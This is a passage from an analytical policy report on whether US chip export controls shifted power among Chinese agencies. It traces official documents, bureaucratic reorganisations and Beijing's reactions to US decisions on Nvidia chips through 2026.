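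These texts predate the trade war, but not all American pressure. CSIS cites a 2002 US policy review that described a goal of selling China older chipmaking machines but not advanced ones. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance gave Chinese officials a reason to distrust American hardware. In 2015 Washington stopped Intel from supplying processors to several Chinese supercomputing centres. The early documents show that self-reliance didn't originate with the US measures of 2018 and later, but they don't show what Beijing would have planned without any US restrictions.

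### The argument that self-reliance came first

FDD bases part of its defence of the controls on this chronology, and quotes Made in China 2025 and the five-year plans for 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 as evidence.

The quotations vary in how well they support FDD's case. The passage from the 2016 plan calls for developing integrated circuits alongside displays and wearable devices, which almost any government promoting its electronics industry might write. The later plan dates from March 2021, after Washington had acted against ZTE, Huawei and SMIC, so it cannot show that self-reliance came before US pressure, though it does predate the country-wide controls of October 2022. The 2015 roadmap is much better evidence because it sets deadlines for replacing imports.

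In its analysis of China's localisation drive, CSIS argues that US export controls gave Chinese companies their own reason to buy domestic chips and equipment, since they might lose American suppliers overnight. Officials had pressed them to buy Chinese for decades, with disappointing results, because foreign products were generally better. Chinese firms supplied about 10–15% of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened and 35% by 2025, above the 30% target in Made in China 2025.

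The increase fits the reply, but it also came in the target year that planners had set a decade earlier. Part of it may be a delayed result of an old programme. However, China's overall chip supply was only about 30% domestic, against a 2025 target of 70%, so setting a target did not guarantee that it would be met.

CSIS's other study, on the true impact of the controls, casts more doubt on the idea that they accelerated China's shift away from foreign equipment. It distinguishes the desire to replace that equipment from success in doing so. Research spending by Chinese equipment makers grew very fast both before and after the controls, and its growth rate slowed somewhat after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells without any US export controls on the equipment for making them. But the study's market figures end in 2023, when Chinese suppliers held 9.6% of their home market, or 15%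 on another estimate, so the later jump in their share isn't included.

The same study presents strong evidence that Chinese leaders wanted self-reliance after the ZTE ban. Their speeches described the ban as a turning point and used it to justify self-reliance. The central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" for semiconductors. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, a project involving more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant US export controls applied to YMTC at the time, but its managers were responding to what had happened to other firms.

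Companies' growing desire for self-reliance matters more to who has power in Beijing than any change in output. A planner who asks for subsidies is in a stronger position once companies such as YMTC share his goal, even if Chinese lithography machines arrive no sooner. YMTC's project is good evidence that US pressure helped the self-reliance camp win over its customers, because the company acted soon after seeing another firm lose its supplies and before losing any of its own.

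### One word for safety and security

The documents since 2018 have more to do with AI, but they need some care to read because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, which in English usually means protection from accidents, and security, which means protection from enemies. *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a State Council Information Office white paper with parallel Chinese and English text, translates *anquan* as "security" in "political security" but as "safety" in "safety of the people". It uses both words for AI and nuclear power, and "biosafety and biosecurity" for biology.

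*Anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety", so a foreign analyst can misread a party body's request for better *anquan* governance of AI. The request looks like a gain for the police and the censors if she translates the word as "security", and for the scientists who worry about dangerous models if she translates it as "safety". The drafters may have meant both, or may have chosen the word because ministries that disagree could all accept it.

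Counting how often *anquan* appears in successive documents is therefore a poor way to measure the influence of the security services. The national security part of the five-year plan adopted in 2026 uses the same word in discussing hostile forces and subversion as it does for medicines, mines and food "from farm to table". It is better to look at which dangers the drafters list next to the word and which agency they ask to deal with them.

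### The documents since 2018

Official language hardened first, when the Central Committee in October 2020 called "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in science and technology the strategic support for national development. The 2006 plan had used "indigenous innovation", which sounds more like a research policy. The new phrase came seventeen months after the US put Huawei on the Entity List and two years before ChatGPT, so enthusiasm for chatbots cannot explain it. The change is some of the better evidence in the documents that US pressure made self-reliance a higher priority, although the pandemic had also made leaders nervous about supply chains.

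On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission. According to the official summary, security problems had become much more complex and difficult, and officials should prepare for the worst case and improve the *anquan* (safety or security) governance of network data and AI. This gave the commission an explicit interest in AI about seven months after the first country-wide chip controls, but also six months after ChatGPT appeared. The summary did not name the United States or list any AI dangers, so it could reflect concern about American espionage, loss of control over AI models or offensive chatbot output.

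In July 2024, the Central Committee's Third Plenum adopted a decision on reform that mentioned AI in several places. In a passage on online culture and content, the Committee called for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI. In the chapter on national security, next to cybersecurity and biosecurity, it called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "safety". In the same chapter, it sought stronger tools against foreign sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for one country applying its laws to people and firms elsewhere. The Committee did not connect this foreign pressure to AI oversight or say which agency would be responsible for that oversight.

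In April 2025, the month Washington began requiring a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, the Politburo held a study session on AI. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* explains that an outside expert leads such sessions and that the choice of topic can signal what senior leaders consider important. According to the official summary, Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told his colleagues to "face disparities head-on" and concentrate on high-end chips and basic software. He said China should have AI hardware and software that it controls.

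The summary mentions neither the United States nor export controls, but foreign readers made the connection. Reuters' *Xi calls for AI self-reliance amid tariff war with United States* (2025) did so in its headline, and the newsletter Sinocism called the session more bad news for Nvidia. They were probably right, because US export controls were restricting China's access to high-end chips when Xi complained of a shortage in April 2025. Still, at the Politburo's only earlier session on AI, in October 2018, Xi had also wanted China to control the core technologies itself.

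Xi's language on risk changed less. In a 2025 speech mainly about development, he repeated his 2018 call for safe, reliable and controllable AI. He added a warning about "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. He also said AI could be an "international public good".

The May 2025 white paper contains the most direct complaint about foreign pressure. It accuses "certain countries" of abusing export controls and waging tariff, trade and technology wars in the name of security, and calls the result a serious threat to China's security and development. It names the United States when condemning the tariffs that country had just announced, but not in the sentences about technology. NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, summarises a broader argument in the paper that China must unite under the Party because of pressure from Western sanctions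 and infiltration. In this argument, foreign hostility strengthens the case for the leadership as a whole rather than for any single agency.

The paper offers less clear evidence that US pressure explains the push for self-reliance. It covers self-reliance in its section on development, which lists high-end chips alongside basic materials, industrial software and crop seeds. Chip controls don't explain why seeds are on that list. Beijing wants to reduce dependence in general, and US measures have probably made chips a higher priority on a list that would exist anyway.

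The white paper places AI under the security of "emerging fields", along with cybersecurity and data. It mentions a system to supervise and assess AI safety, in almost the same Chinese words as the 2017 AI plan. The system, previously a supporting measure for development, now appears in a chapter on national security. This is weak evidence that the security camp is taking over the subject, because a national security white paper has to put AI under security if it mentions AI at all.

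AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, is a technical document written under the CAC's guidance. China's national computer emergency response centre organised research institutes and companies to write it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society. It covers loss of human control, as well as made-up answers, electricity use and help with nuclear or chemical weapons. Its measures include watermarks, kill switches and shared risk databases.

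The stated reason for the new version is technical progress, such as AI agents and small open models, not foreign pressure. In the first version, from 2024, the CAC's experts did include foreign pressure among the risks. They warned that some countries could use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. American officials regard chip controls as protection against dangerous Chinese AI.

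The framework strengthens the CAC's position in AI. Geopolitechs suggests that annual updates let the agency keep its influence without issuing new binding rules. The agency gained influence partly through work on the risks that worry foreign scientists.

Janes reported that the National People's Congress adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, in March 2026. EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, describes rising protectionism, greater threats from "hegemony and power politics", and more intense rivalry between major countries, without naming those countries. The plan promises "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and several other technologies.

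The plan puts AI risk management in the part on digital development, alongside rules for algorithms and platforms. The chapter on the national security system ranks political security first and calls for stronger efforts against sanctions, but does not mention AI by name. Elsewhere, the plan calls for using AI in public security work to help with monitoring and early warning. The planners and the companies gain the most, since the plan gives leading firms more freedom to choose technical approaches and spend state research money.

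| Document | Foreign pressure in the text | Who gains | Where AI risk appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science plan, 2006 | General dependence on foreign technology | MOST | Not covered |
| Big Fund, 2014 | Dependence on imported chips | MIIT, finance ministry, chip firms | Not covered |
| National Security Law, 2015 | Foreign infiltration and sabotage | Central National Security Commission | Not covered |
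| Made in China 2025, 2015 | Foreign competition, dependence on imports | MIIT, domestic manufacturers | Not covered |
| AI plan, 2017 | International competition | MOST | Development |
| National Security Commission, May 2023 | A harsher security environment | The commission | Security |
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | Sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction" | No agency named for AI | Security, with chatbots under online content |
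| Politburo session, April 2025 | None stated | Chip and software developers | Development, with cooperation as foreign policy |
| White paper, May 2025 | Technology wars and abuse of export controls | The Party leadership in general | Security |
| Safety Framework 2.0, September 2025 | None in the announcement | CAC and its technical bodies | Security, in the technical sense |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Hegemony and major-country rivalry | Planners, leading firms | Development, with global governance as foreign policy |

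The last column depends heavily on the kind of document. Security texts put AI risk under security, and economic texts put it under development. A list of documents in date order could therefore suggest a false trend if more security texts came out in some years than in others. Comparing each five-year plan with the previous one avoids this problem.

Several specialists compared China's new five-year plan with the 2021 plan in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum hosted by Stanford. Paul Triolo finds the new plan sharper and more security-driven, with more about bottlenecks and control of critical technologies. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six. But Triolo points out that the old plan predates both the 2022 US export controls and ChatGPT. The rise in mentions is probably due more to ChatGPT than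 to the controls.

The new plan contains measures to pool computing power nationally, restrain careless local data-centre projects and move companies onto large cloud platforms. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China attributes these measures to US chip export controls, because a country that can't buy enough advanced chips has to get more out of the ones it has. A shortage explains rationing better than excitement about AI does, since excitement would give Beijing a reason to build more data centres. Schaefer also says that local governments had been wasting capital on badly planned centres, which Beijing would have wanted to stop in any case. The comparison supports the claim that US pressure reinforced planning and self-reliance, but provides little evidence that it gave the intelligence services or the police more authority over AI.

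The clearest responses to foreign pressure in official documents are laws on subjects other than AI. China enacted its Export Control Law in 2020, and its Data Security Law and Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in 2021. These laws gave commercial, diplomatic and data officials new powers. The State Council Information Office presents the sanctions law as a defence of China's interests and lists "reciprocal countermeasures" among the data law's functions. The office also cites the revised Counter-Espionage Law, which widened the legal definition of spying in 2023 and directly helps the MSS. The office insists that these measures will not affect normal scientific and academic exchange.

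The official texts have not turned against cooperation on risk. The 2026 plan calls for China to work with researchers from all countries on basic science and to promote a World AI Cooperation Organization. Geopolitechs describes Framework 2.0 as calling for global rules through the United Nations, the G20, APEC and the BRICS group. The United States is one member among many in the first three and does not belong to BRICS. These positions required no concessions from Beijing, so they are weak evidence that the advocates of cooperation kept their influence.

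### Committees, audiences and silences

Ministries and provinces comment on drafts of party and state documents, and officials negotiate the wording until the leadership approves it. The final text usually includes something each of them wanted. The 2026 plan, for example, promises both unconventional measures for domestic chips and wider opening to the world, and leaves open what happens when the two conflict. A sentence about AI safety shows that the leadership was willing to approve it, but not who proposed it, who resisted it or what they received in return.

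Firm commitments, such as an office with a mandate, a deadline or a budget, are more informative than phrases about balancing development and security, because someone has to give something up to make them. For example, the Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The two larger rounds followed US restrictions, which is consistent with US pressure accelerating investment. A successful industrial fund might have grown anyway, but Beijing also had reasons to shrink this one, since investigators detained several of its managers for corruption in 2022.

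Readers outside China may also see a different text. CSIS's *What China's 2025 White Paper Says About Its Maritime Strategy* notes that the white paper aims to improve foreign understanding of China's approach to security. The Chinese text lists others' continued control of some key core technologies among the country's risks, but the official English version omits this. The English also uses "critical technologies" for a Chinese phrase that means "chokepoint" technologies and literally refers to being held by the neck. An analyst working from the English would underestimate how much the paper emphasizes foreign control of technology.

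When an official document doesn't mention the United States, the omission is similarly hard to interpret. Chinese leaders usually avoid naming the country in formal documents, whatever they think of it. Xi made an exception in March 2023, when he told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China, which had brought severe challenges to its development. Given that speech, an analyst can infer very little about his motives from the fact that the 2025 Politburo summary doesn't name the United States.

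An official document that blames American sanctions may overstate their influence, because a ministry that wants money for chips has every reason to mention them, even if it had wanted the same money for years. The claim about power could still be true, since it requires only that American hostility give such a ministry a more persuasive argument. But to show that the argument persuaded anyone, an analyst would have to find an issue that was decided in the ministry's favor only after the sanctions.

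## Changes in agencies, mandates and appointments

When Beijing creates an office or moves a responsibility, one agency often gains authority at another's expense. Reorganisations are therefore better evidence of which agencies are gaining power than the wording of plans, which can satisfy every agency. Authority over AI has moved several times since 2020. American pressure clearly influenced two of the changes, the creation of a Party commission on science and the growth of China's own export controls. It had much less influence on the rise of the internet regulator. The economic planners gained power mainly because American AI companies had pulled ahead.

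### The internet regulator

The CAC had only a marginal role when the State Council published its AI plan in 2017. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, it became the dominant technology regulator between 2020 and 2022, while MOST fell clearly behind. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms date from March 2022 and its rules on deepfakes from January 2023. It wrote them to control information. Apps such as Douyin were choosing the news for hundreds of millions of people, and a personalised feed could push the official headlines out of sight.

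Beijing would have had this worry without any US measures. The Didi case offers some support for an American connection, because the CAC investigated the ride-hailing company in 2021 immediately after it listed in New York, when US law had begun to require more access to Chinese companies' audit records. But during the same crackdown officials fined Alibaba for monopolistic practices and wrecked the private tutoring industry, and neither action had much to do with Washington.

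In July 2023 the Carnegie Endowment called the CAC the clear leader on AI, but thought its position might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content. The CAC's work has since moved beyond online content too. TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has a new working group on AI safety and security, WG9, which leads many of the technical standards that build on the 2025 safety framework. Sheehan, writing in 2026, expects WG9 to become a key part of how the party-state deals with severe risks, but mentions no official reason for its creation. The framework cites technical progress, so a US cause is hard to see, except that American companies made much of that progress.

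### The 2023 reorganisation

In March 2023 the leadership announced a new Central Science and Technology Commission and made the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) its office. According to CSET's translation of the official *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), the commission chooses strategic research tasks, decides where national laboratories go, and coordinates military and civilian research. It replaced four "leading groups", which are coordinating committees with less authority. The three main ones belonged to the State Council, so the Party took over a policy area that the premier had traditionally run.

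Xinhua's *China to restructure ministry in sci-tech self-reliance drive* (2023) reports that State Councilor Xiao Jie told the legislature China had to improve its management of science in the face of international competition and "external containment and suppression". He was explaining the restructuring of the science ministry, five months after the first country-wide chip controls. Few official statements come closer to saying that foreign pressure changed who runs technology policy.

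Earlier cases make his explanation more believable. *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung et al., 2023) describes three occasions when China responded to a foreign shock by setting up a high-level technology body. The shocks were the split with the Soviet Union, the sanctions of 1989, and the US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The first body, created in 1962, coordinated 26 ministries in the effort to build nuclear weapons and missiles.

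But according to the same paper, a formal redesign of the science system had been under way since 2018. One of its aims, to stop MOST from both managing research projects and judging them, was already in the reorganisation plan of March 2018, a month before the ZTE ban. The 2023 reform plan gives stronger central leadership by the Party as the reason for creating the science commission. It gives the same reason for a new finance commission, which US chip policy cannot explain. Xi would probably have moved science policy from the State Council to the Party without US pressure, but that pressure probably made the move more urgent and gave the new science commission its main task.

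MOST moved closer to the Party leadership but lost funding and day-to-day work. According to the Chinese text of the speech (Xiao 2023, *关于国务院机构改革方案的说明*), MIIT took over high-technology zones and plans for turning research into industry, the agriculture ministry took over rural science, and the human resources ministry took over the recruitment of foreign experts. Chemistry World described MIIT as the apparent big winner. The transfers helped the self-reliance camp, and none of the work went to the police or the intelligence services.

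Some of MOST's losses were in AI ethics. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission had been a decision-making body of the State Council, but the reform plan turned it into an expert committee under the new Party commission. MOST had also led the early push for ethics reviews in sensitive fields such as AI, but Sheehan notes that MIIT took the lead on the final regulation in 2025. If any part of the government represented the scientists and policy scholars who worry about AI risk before 2023, it was probably MOST, so these changes are some evidence that this group lost influence to industrial officials. However, no public document connects the loss to the United States.

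It is unclear how much the new commission has done about AI. *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (Goodrich, 2024) found almost no public reference linking it to AI or semiconductors, though Goodrich was nearly certain that it worked on both in private. The decisions he could trace included a laboratory in Xinjiang for extracting very deep oil and a large project on deep-earth exploration and mining. The commission's provincial counterparts talk mostly about bottleneck technologies and Party leadership.

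### The planners' unannounced role

China's government has not announced the NDRC's coordinating role, so there is no official date or reason for it. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group drawn from across the government, but could not confirm this.

The strongest public evidence of a shift in power is the order in which agencies signed China's 2023 rules for generative AI. The Carnegie Endowment explains that Chinese officials treat the order of signatures as one measure of an agency's influence. The NDRC signed second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies, and Sheehan says it has kept that place on key regulations since. The CAC's draft, published in April, would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which is effectively impossible. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published objections,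 Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final rules issued in July were softer. The NDRC has also promoted assessments of how new regulations will affect the economy and business confidence, which gives planners a way to object to security rules.

Sheehan attributes the NDRC's new role to ChatGPT, which revealed an alarming gap with the United States just after a two-year crackdown on Chinese technology companies. The Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on the economy. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and people had protested against the Covid lockdowns. The chip controls added to the alarm, since nobody knew in late 2022 that they would do little harm at first. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

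The NDRC might well have gained this role without any export controls, because a successful American product was enough to show the leadership that China was behind. The reported leading group on semiconductors at the NDRC fits the claim about US pressure better, since Washington restricted chips. Asia Society reports that Huang Ru, an academician in microelectronics and a vice chair of the NDRC, manages the group's AI organisation. If American pressure strengthens the self-reliance camp, we would expect appointments like hers.

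### Control over data

The National Data Administration, which the 2023 reorganisation placed under the NDRC, took over the CAC's planning for "digital China", smart cities and the sharing of national information resources, while the CAC kept data security. Sheehan describes the difference between the two agencies' roles as one between regulating data and unleashing it. The new agency's first director, Liu Liehong, had once been a deputy head of the CAC, and Sheehan suggests that his appointment was a political compromise. Liu had also worked at MIIT and run the telecoms company China Unicom, so he may simply have been well qualified.

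In the same speech, Xiao Jie blamed foreign suppression when explaining the science commission but did not mention it when explaining the data agency. He said China needed to manage and use its data because the digital economy was important for development and national competitiveness. A Chinese official's silence about foreign pressure usually proves little, but Xiao was willing to mention it elsewhere in the speech, so his omission is fairly good evidence that the data agency had mainly domestic causes.

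The development side has continued to gain control over data. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) reports that China National Data Group, a state company, opened on 20 October 2026. The National Data Administration will write policy while the company does the commercial work, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. At the launch, Ding Xuexiang called the company's creation an important strategic decision taken at the highest level, according to *Китай создал государственную компанию для развития ИИ и управления национальными данными* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. Asia Society says private firms had resisted early efforts to inventory their data. This may explain why Beijing wanted a company of its own.

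### China's own export controls

MOFCOM's gains have the clearest American cause. *Understanding China's Export Controls*, a report by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, traces the system back to the late 1990s, when it was meant to stop the spread of weapons. The Export Control Law of 2020 turned it into a means of economic pressure. Beijing can now restrict almost any advanced technology with military uses, including when another country re-exports it, and the law allows retaliation against governments that abuse export controls. In October 2025 MOFCOM announced new measures, including some on technology for processing rare earths.

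Qiao-Franco and colleagues argue that Beijing built this system step by step because it believed Washington was using other countries' dependence on American technology as a weapon. They also find that the controls serve Chinese industrial policy, so Beijing would have had a reason to want some of them even without that belief.

MOFCOM has gained a powerful tool, though the NDRC can still overrule the ministry in sensitive cases. MOFCOM's gain has not clearly reduced scientific cooperation. One chapter of the Dutch-funded report finds that China has avoided blanket rules for universities and kept enough flexibility to stay open where that suits its policy.

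| Change | Date | Who gained | Who lost | Did officials cite foreign pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on algorithms and deepfakes | 2022–2023 | CAC | MOST, technology companies | No |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | March 2023 | Party leadership, MIIT | State Council, parts of MOST | Yes |
| Coordination of AI policy | 2023, unannounced | NDRC | CAC | No public reason |
| National Data Administration | March 2023 | NDRC | CAC | No |
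| Working group on AI safety (WG9) | By 2026 | CAC | No visible loser | No known reason |
| Chinese export controls | 2020–2025 | MOFCOM | No visible loser in Beijing | Yes |

The security apparatus made few gains visible to outsiders from the two changes that officials linked to foreign pressure. The Cyberspace Administration of China, its most prominent member in AI policy, lost influence to the National Development and Reform Commission twice in 2023, when the US chip controls were new.

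### The cycle of control and growth

The Carnegie Endowment has a theory that explains the CAC's losses. Chinese leaders want both control and growth. They tighten regulation when they think China is technologically strong and the economy is doing well, and loosen it when growth slows or China seems to be falling behind. Carnegie divides the years since 2017 into four eras, which the table shows alongside the US measures of the time.

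| Era | Leaders' view of China | Regulation | Leading agency | US measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up, with growth around 6.5% | Light | MOST | Tariffs, ZTE ban, Huawei blacklisting |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up, with growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Tight | CAC | SMIC blacklisting |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Looser | CAC and NDRC | Country-wide chip controls, then wider ones |
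| Since early 2025 | Close to the frontier after DeepSeek, with a weak economy | Mixed | Unclear | H20 restrictions, then some relaxation |

After October 2022, the CAC, which regulates content, had to soften its rules and share its authority. If American pressure strengthened all the security bodies, the CAC would have been expected to gain the most. Chinese leaders thought they were behind and needed their companies to move faster, so officials who promised growth were more persuasive. In this episode the United States helped the planners at the CAC's expense, which supports the first part of the claim and counts against the second.

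The episode also shows that an American lead and American hostility can push Beijing in different directions. The lead gives Chinese leaders a reason to free their developers from regulation, while the hostility gives them a reason to fear spies and cut-off supplies. Chip controls do both, because they are hostile acts meant to preserve the lead. If they keep China behind, Carnegie's theory implies that Beijing will regulate its AI companies lightly. That could weaken the CAC's work on severe risks as well as its censorship, an outcome few supporters of the controls would want.

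A theory with two causes can easily fit a record of only four eras. Technological confidence and economic growth mostly moved together until 2025, so we cannot tell from the record which mattered more. The effects of the chip controls, ChatGPT and the lockdown protests are even harder to separate, because all three came within about two months in late 2022. The theory is also mainly about rules for companies, and the intelligence services could have gained power over researchers while the CAC was relaxing its rules for chatbots.

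In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Confidence returned, though the economy stayed weak. In March, regulators adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content, and the standards committee of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) later took on more of the work on severe risks. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) also received the lead role in the AI+ plan. Both agencies gained responsibilities, perhaps because AI had become important enough to give everyone more work. This is hard to reconcile with accounts in which one camp's gain must be another's loss.

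### Whether Xi's control leaves any camps

One objection is that Xi and a few subordinates decide everything. If so, ministries only carry out orders and US pressure cannot strengthen one of them against another, which would make most of this analysis irrelevant.

Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, offers partial support. He contrasts fragmented authoritarianism with securitisation, in which leaders treat a subject as a threat to the state and put it under tighter control. He thinks China now combines the two. Local governments and companies still have room to pursue their own interests where markets and growth matter most, but the Party imposes control from above in semiconductors, advanced computing and AI. In his view, decentralisation worked as long as China could buy what it needed abroad. US export bans ended that, and subsidies from local governments and industry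 couldn't make up for the loss.

Bartley's dates don't fit this explanation very well. He says the shift towards central coordination has occurred only since 2022, but the two documents he cites for it are a plan for data centres from July 2021 and guidance on uses of AI from August 2022. Both came before the country-wide chip controls. They could be a response to the earlier blacklistings, or to waste. In July 2025 Xi criticised local governments for reckless and duplicated investment in strategic industries, a complaint he could have made even without sanctions.

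Bartley is also writing mainly about Beijing's power over provinces and companies, whereas the claim about camps concerns agencies within Beijing. Centralisation may make the rivalry between those agencies more important. The NDRC's opinion matters more to a city now than it did when the city could build its own data centres.

Asia Society describes the capital itself as "fragmented by design". Several agencies pursue overlapping goals and check one another, increasingly so since the Party Congress of October 2022. Xi has balanced his senior leaders' portfolios rather than put all of AI under one of them. Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang both chair commissions concerned with AI, which also suggests that Xi is willing to delegate.

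So the strong form of the objection fails, because there are still agencies with different interests and powerful patrons. A weaker version is harder to dismiss, in which Xi wants balance and may compensate the loser whenever one side gains too much. American pressure would then have smaller and shorter effects than the theory predicts. Liu Liehong's appointment to the data agency could be an example. But Asia Society infers Xi's intention from the arrangement of posts, and a leader who has not yet decided who should run AI could have produced the same arrangement.

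### What organisation charts leave out

Even specialists can misjudge a new body when they go by its formal design. In 2023 Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* presumed that Xi would lead the science commission, as did Naughton and colleagues. State media later disclosed that Ding was the chair, but the full membership remains secret.

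A list of formal posts can also leave out influential people. Naughton and colleagues expected that for a while Liu He, a confidant of Xi who had just retired as vice premier, would have at least as much influence over technology policy as Ding, probably without a position on the commission.

Public information about spending is also limited. The government has never released its science plan for 2021–2035, and it generally treats the details of its large research consortia as classified. Outsiders can see that the NDRC signs second on a regulation, but they can't compare what the planners and the security services spend on AI.

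The gap in the evidence is largest for the MSS. Asia Society warns that parts of the security apparatus may have more power than the diplomats whom foreigners meet. But neither Asia Society nor Sheehan says how many people at the MSS work on AI, whether it can stop a model's release, or how its role has changed since 2018. Its absence from the list of winners is therefore weak evidence that it has not gained power. The NDRC, an economic agency that deals with companies every day, became the coordinator of AI policy without any announcement, and an intelligence service could gain a comparable role even less visibly.

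## How Beijing responded to US decisions on Nvidia chips

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is easier to follow than its bureaucratic reorganisations, because Nvidia has to publish its sales and Chinese buyers talk to journalists. Between April 2025 and November 2026, Washington blocked one Nvidia chip, allowed its sale again, offered China a better one, and then moved to cut off the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese agencies mostly discouraged purchases when Washington allowed them. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim, in which US hostility strengthens the self-reliance camp and US concessions weaken it.

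### The H20 and the reported insult

In April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence to export the H20, the weakened chip that Nvidia sold in China, and shipments stopped. Nvidia told investors that US officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. Beijing did not retaliate against Nvidia. He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads the trade talks, met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and told him that China would welcome a larger Nvidia presence, according to a Xinhua account reported by Fortune.

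On 14 July Nvidia announced that the Trump administration had promised it licences. The two governments disagreed about why. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Washington had agreed to resume sales as part of a deal over Chinese magnets, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks*. MOFCOM replied on 18 July that Washington had acted on its own initiative, according to Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*. On MOFCOM's account, Beijing owed nothing for the chips and could refuse them without giving up something its negotiators had won.

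MOFCOM itself was friendly to Nvidia. The day before its statement, Commerce Minister Wang Wentao met Huang and assured him that China still wanted foreign investment, according to Geopolitechs' *The third day of Jensen Huang’s visit to Beijing*.

Lutnick explained the American decision on CNBC on 15 July. He said the United States was not selling China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and that the idea was to sell enough that Chinese developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack". Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* points out that in China, talk of foreigners selling something addictive recalls the Opium Wars.

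The claim that this remark changed Chinese policy comes from a single Financial Times report of August 2025, which relied on unnamed sources. According to Mint's *China acts to curb Nvidia chip sales*, which summarizes that report, two of the sources said that some senior leaders found the remark "insulting" and that policymakers then looked for ways to restrict purchases. About a week after the broadcast, the CAC advised ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop placing new H20 orders, citing security. It used "window guidance", which is informal advice with no published text. Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025), a jokier retelling of the same report, adds that MIIT repeated the warning in private and that the NDRC urged companies to avoid all Nvidia products. Companies delayed or cut their orders.

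Someone close to the policymakers also told the Financial Times that the remark gave the coalition of regulators "one more reason" to push companies towards Chinese chips. The coalition was therefore already pushing before Lutnick spoke. His remark may have sped up the policy, or won over senior leaders who had been content to let companies buy Nvidia chips, but this source does not credit him with starting it.

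The leaders may also have minded what Lutnick said more than how he said it. He had described a plan to keep China dependent, which advocates of self-reliance had warned about for years. The leaders could have inferred this plan without him. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the administration's argument that a fixed limit on exports would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and that selling the H20 would prevent this. A more tactful official defending the same policy would have helped Huawei's supporters in Beijing in much the same way.

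### The summons over alleged backdoors

On 31 July the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20 (hidden ways for outsiders to get into the chip). Unlike the guidance, the summons is officially confirmed, because the CAC announced it on its website (Fortune, 2025). The agency invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A summons is not normally a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

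The CAC cited statements by Americans as evidence, but no tests of its own. It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that US experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (TRT World, 2025). The lawmakers wanted tracking to catch smugglers, so the CAC was using a proposal for enforcing US export controls as a reason to distrust US chips.

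This link between US pressure and Chinese policy is better documented than the insult because the CAC stated it in writing. The stated reason may still have been a pretext. The Financial Times reported that the agency had been telling companies to stop buying the chips for more than a week before it asked Nvidia for an explanation.

In September the CAC went further. It told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. *China blocks sale of Nvidia AI chips* (Wu, Leng and Bradshaw 2025), a Financial Times report, cites three people with knowledge of the order and connects it to Beijing's effort to boost domestic industry. Regulators had recently called in Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu to report how their own chips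 compared with Nvidia's China models, according to a passage of the Financial Times report quoted in *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China* (Bishop 2025). The request for this comparison suggests that regulators were deciding whether China could do without Nvidia's chips, rather than reacting to an insult.

### The H200, from refusal to rationing

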